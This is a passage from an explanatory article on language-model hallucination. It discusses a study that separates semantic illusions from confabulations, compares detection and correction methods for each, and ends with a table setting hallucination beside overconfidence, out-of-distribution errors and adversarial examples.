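| Detected errors corrected, no invitation | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with invitation | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The clearest result is that these methods corrected nearly a third of the semantic illusions they detected but almost none of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations, though retrieving a document helps only if it contains the missing fact. They too had more success with semantic illusions.

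This gap could partly result from how the labels are defined. A confabulation is by definition a question that no rewording fixes, so a method that works by rewording the prompt would be expected to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were never given the rewordings, and that the gap also appeared for methods that do not use rewording. This only partly answers the objection, because if a model almost never produces the correct answer, any method that chooses among the model's own answers will rarely have a correct one to choose.

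The best warning sign also depended on the type of error. Signals in the wording worked best for expressed uncertainty and worst for confabulations, which contain no verbal sign of doubt. Among uncertainty signals, those from the model's inner layers detected confabulations best. Methods that check whether several answers agree in meaning were best at correcting semantic illusions, where the answers vary.

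Kim and colleagues also report that detectors scored expressed uncertainty highest, and they count this as a failure because expressed uncertainty is not hallucination under their definition. This criticism seems too harsh when the labels come from the version with the invitation, because many of those questions probably received an unhedged wrong answer in their original wording, and a detector that flagged such an answer was correct.

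The study covers two fairly small models and one kind of task, so the proportions may be quite different for the largest chatbots or for long answers. But the difference in how well corrections work held for both models and for every number of rewordings tried. This is good evidence that a single hallucination rate combines errors that need different remedies.

### Input sensitivity and missing knowledge

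The two groups look like problems described in earlier work. Semantic illusions depend on the wording of the input, much as adversarial examples depend on small changes to an image. Confabulations resemble wrong answers to the question about a stranger's birthday, where the model lacks the fact. Kim and colleagues describe the groups by sensitivity to prompts and access to knowledge. They do not link them to adversarial or out-of-distribution errors, so any such link is an interpretation of their results.

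Semantic illusions partly fit the definition of adversarial examples, because the wording changes, the right answer stays the same, and the model's answer switches between right and wrong. One of the 14 methods, SECA, is an attack that searches for natural rewordings that keep a prompt's meaning but make a model hallucinate. Its prompts are much closer to the altered panda than Yao and colleagues' garbled prompts are.

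In a typical semantic illusion, however, the model is wrong under most wordings, and researchers have to search for the rare one that produces the right answer. Adversarial examples are the reverse, since an image classifier labels the panda correctly under nearly all small changes and an attacker has to search for the rare one that causes an error. The illusion therefore looks more like a fact the model learned weakly than a reliable answer that fails in rare cases.

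Confabulations fit missing knowledge better, although the study's questions were ordinary trivia, not unfamiliar inputs. The label also covers facts in the training text that the model did not learn well enough to recall, and misconceptions it learned thoroughly. Supplying a document would help with a forgotten fact, but to correct a misconception, the model would also have to follow the document over what it had learned.

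A semantic illusion and a confabulation can look identical to a reader, just as the adult and the child can give the same answer to the question about Moses. If most hallucinations are one or the other, it is more useful to ask which kind a particular falsehood is than whether hallucination as a whole is a new error. The division is probably not sharp, because a model can store a fact more or less reliably and may produce the correct answer for half the wordings of a question, a tenth of them or none.

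### The four errors compared

In the table, "hallucination" covers both confabulations and semantic illusions. The entries describe typical cases.

| | Overconfidence on ordinary inputs | High confidence on unfamiliar inputs | Adversarial example | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | No special trigger; the input resembles the training data | An input of a kind that the training data did not represent | A change, usually slight, that someone chose to cause an error | Often an ordinary question; sometimes its wording, an unusual input or faulty training data |
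| **Right answer** | On the list of labels | Often missing from the list; static has none | On the list, and the same as before the change | Possible to express in words, but the model may not have learned it |
| **Output** | One label, right or wrong | One label, often with no correct option | One wrong label | Text that makes one or more false or unsupported claims |
| **Confidence** | Higher than the rate of correct answers | Can be near 100%, though usually lower than on familiar inputs | Often high | Anything from very low to very high; the wording often hides it |
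| **Warning sign** | A gap between confidence and accuracy over many labelled examples | Low confidence or unusual internal features, unless the input resembles a familiar one | Few reliable signs; confidence often gives no warning | Disagreement between repeated answers, high entropy or internal signals; least reliable for firm mistakes |
| **Remedy** | Temperature scaling or a different training loss | Rejecting flagged inputs, or training on outside examples | Adversarial training, which gives partial protection | Abstention and scoring that rewards it; supplying the missing fact; rewording the question if the model has some knowledge of the answer |
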